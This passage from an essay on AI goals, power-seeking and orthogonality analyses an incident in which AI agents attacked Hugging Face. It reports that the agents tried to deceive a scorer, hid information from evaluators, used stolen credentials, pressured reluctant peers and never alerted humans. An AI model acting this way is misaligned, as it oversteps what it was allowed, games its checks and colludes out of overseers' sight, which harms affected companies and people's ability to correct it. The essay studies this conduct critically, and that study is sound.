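Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something interesting. Brad Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that the characters models learn to play, together with reinforcement learning, can make models tend to seek power even where it serves no further purpose. A model that is good at hacking but bad at judging which actions serve a larger plan could then take dangerous steps in a plan with no chance of success. The attack partly fits this description, since the agents showed great skill in trying to deceive a scorer that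 did not exist.

A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, proposed the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is close to what Bostrom means by convergent instrumental goals. Arepo complains that people apply the term too loosely, but it is easier to justify here than in most cases because the records show which resources the agents sought and some of the reasons they gave.

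### Self-sacrifice and scruples

The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that the attackers did not seem to care about their own survival apart from their task, and that there is no evidence that they resisted shutdown. He contrasts them with evolved creatures, whose drive to preserve themselves persists across situations.

The records support much of this. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. One agent with a large computing budget left hesitated, but went ahead after others urged it to. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes such cases as agents sacrificing their own. Several of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose.

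This counts against the simple prediction that agents will preserve themselves. It is easier to reconcile with Bostrom's version, in which survival is useful only if nothing else will achieve the goal as well. An agent that wanted the group to succeed could sensibly sacrifice itself. But each agent had been assigned its own task, so something must have led it to care about the group. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why. A theory that is compatible with both self-preservation and self-sacrifice predicts less than it seems to, unless it specifies the agent's goal in advance.

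Boudry says that Hugging Face's intervention ended the incident. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, most of the attackers had stopped running before the company locked out the rest, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued afterwards. Some agents that lost access decided to wait. Waiting is very different from fighting to stay in control, but it isn't quite the acceptance of correction that designers of corrigible agents want.

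The agents were not entirely indifferent to people either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request private data, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person.

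Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried. The agents may still have given people's interests some weight, but too little to outweigh the task or loyalty to the group.

### Linked values and harmful goals

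One reading of this evidence is that models learn clusters of linked values from people. It explains why models that share training data have similar preferences, and why training on bad medical advice can also produce bad attitudes about power. It also fits the attack on Hugging Face, where agents kept promises, apologised for mistakes and pressured reluctant colleagues, much as people do in a close-knit team. If this reading is right, a model trained on human text is unlikely to become a pure paperclip maximiser by accident, and its failures will more often resemble those of a cheat, a bully or a gang member.

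Another reading is that training can still give capable systems harmful goals. Betley and colleagues did this on purpose, at least in that they chose the harmful examples, but OpenAI did not intend to in the Hugging Face case.

These readings are compatible, and the evidence favours both. Some clusters of human values are cruel or tribal, so a model that learns from people will not necessarily be kind. The links between values may even make accidents worse, because one bad lesson can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. They could also help, if teaching a model to be considerate in a few situations made it considerate in many.

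Some people make the stronger claim that morality emerges in *any* agent that pursues a goal. The AI at the mill has to rank its options by how many paperclips they lead to, and decide whether a chance of making many more justifies the risk of losing them all. This is a value system of a sort, but it doesn't include the villagers' welfare. A related proposal is to give an AI thousands of competing goals, so that it takes too long to settle on anything drastic. If every extra goal doubled the calculations needed, 1,000 goals would require about 10³⁰¹, while all the computers on Earth perform roughly 10²⁸ a year. But an AI that gave each goal a weight could score a plan by adding up 1,000 numbers.

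Heylighen's suggestion that models learn some morality from human text is more plausible. The agent that would not email a stranger had presumably learned from people why it shouldn't. But agents from the same population broke into a company's computers, so it is hard to believe that this kind of morality is enough.

### What models trained on human text leave open

The 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested are not 23 independent examples of what a mind can want. When the members of a sample resemble one another, a standard formula gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative about the average:

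effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the size of the sample and r is the correlation between its members. If r were 0.9 for some value that the models share, 23 models would be worth only about 1.1 independent ones. Adding more models trained on the same text would hardly help.

Weak orthogonality is only a claim about which agents are possible, so even many models with goals that include human welfare would not refute it. A highly capable model whose only goal was to make paperclips would be strong evidence that it holds for that goal. Researchers have not found such a model among those described here, but few developers have any reason to make one.

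Strong orthogonality is easier to test, though only for one way of building minds at a time. Researchers could take two copies of the same model, train one to value paperclips in every situation and the other to value human welfare, and then give both the same amount of further training in other skills. If the paperclip copy learned more slowly or kept losing its goal, that would show that valuing paperclips is harder to combine with intelligence than valuing human welfare in that kind of system. The difference might not appear in a system trained without any human writing.

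A moral realist can also reply that present models are not intelligent enough to discover what is right, so their misconduct does not show how a superintelligence would behave. Likewise, if a model treats people well because it learned to do so from human text, its good behaviour is not evidence that intelligence alone would have produced it.

The most informative test case would be a generally capable system that learned about the world without learning from people. Some programs have learned chess and Go entirely by playing against themselves, and they picked up no human values. But they learned only about those games, so they cannot show what goals a general intelligence trained in a similar way would have.
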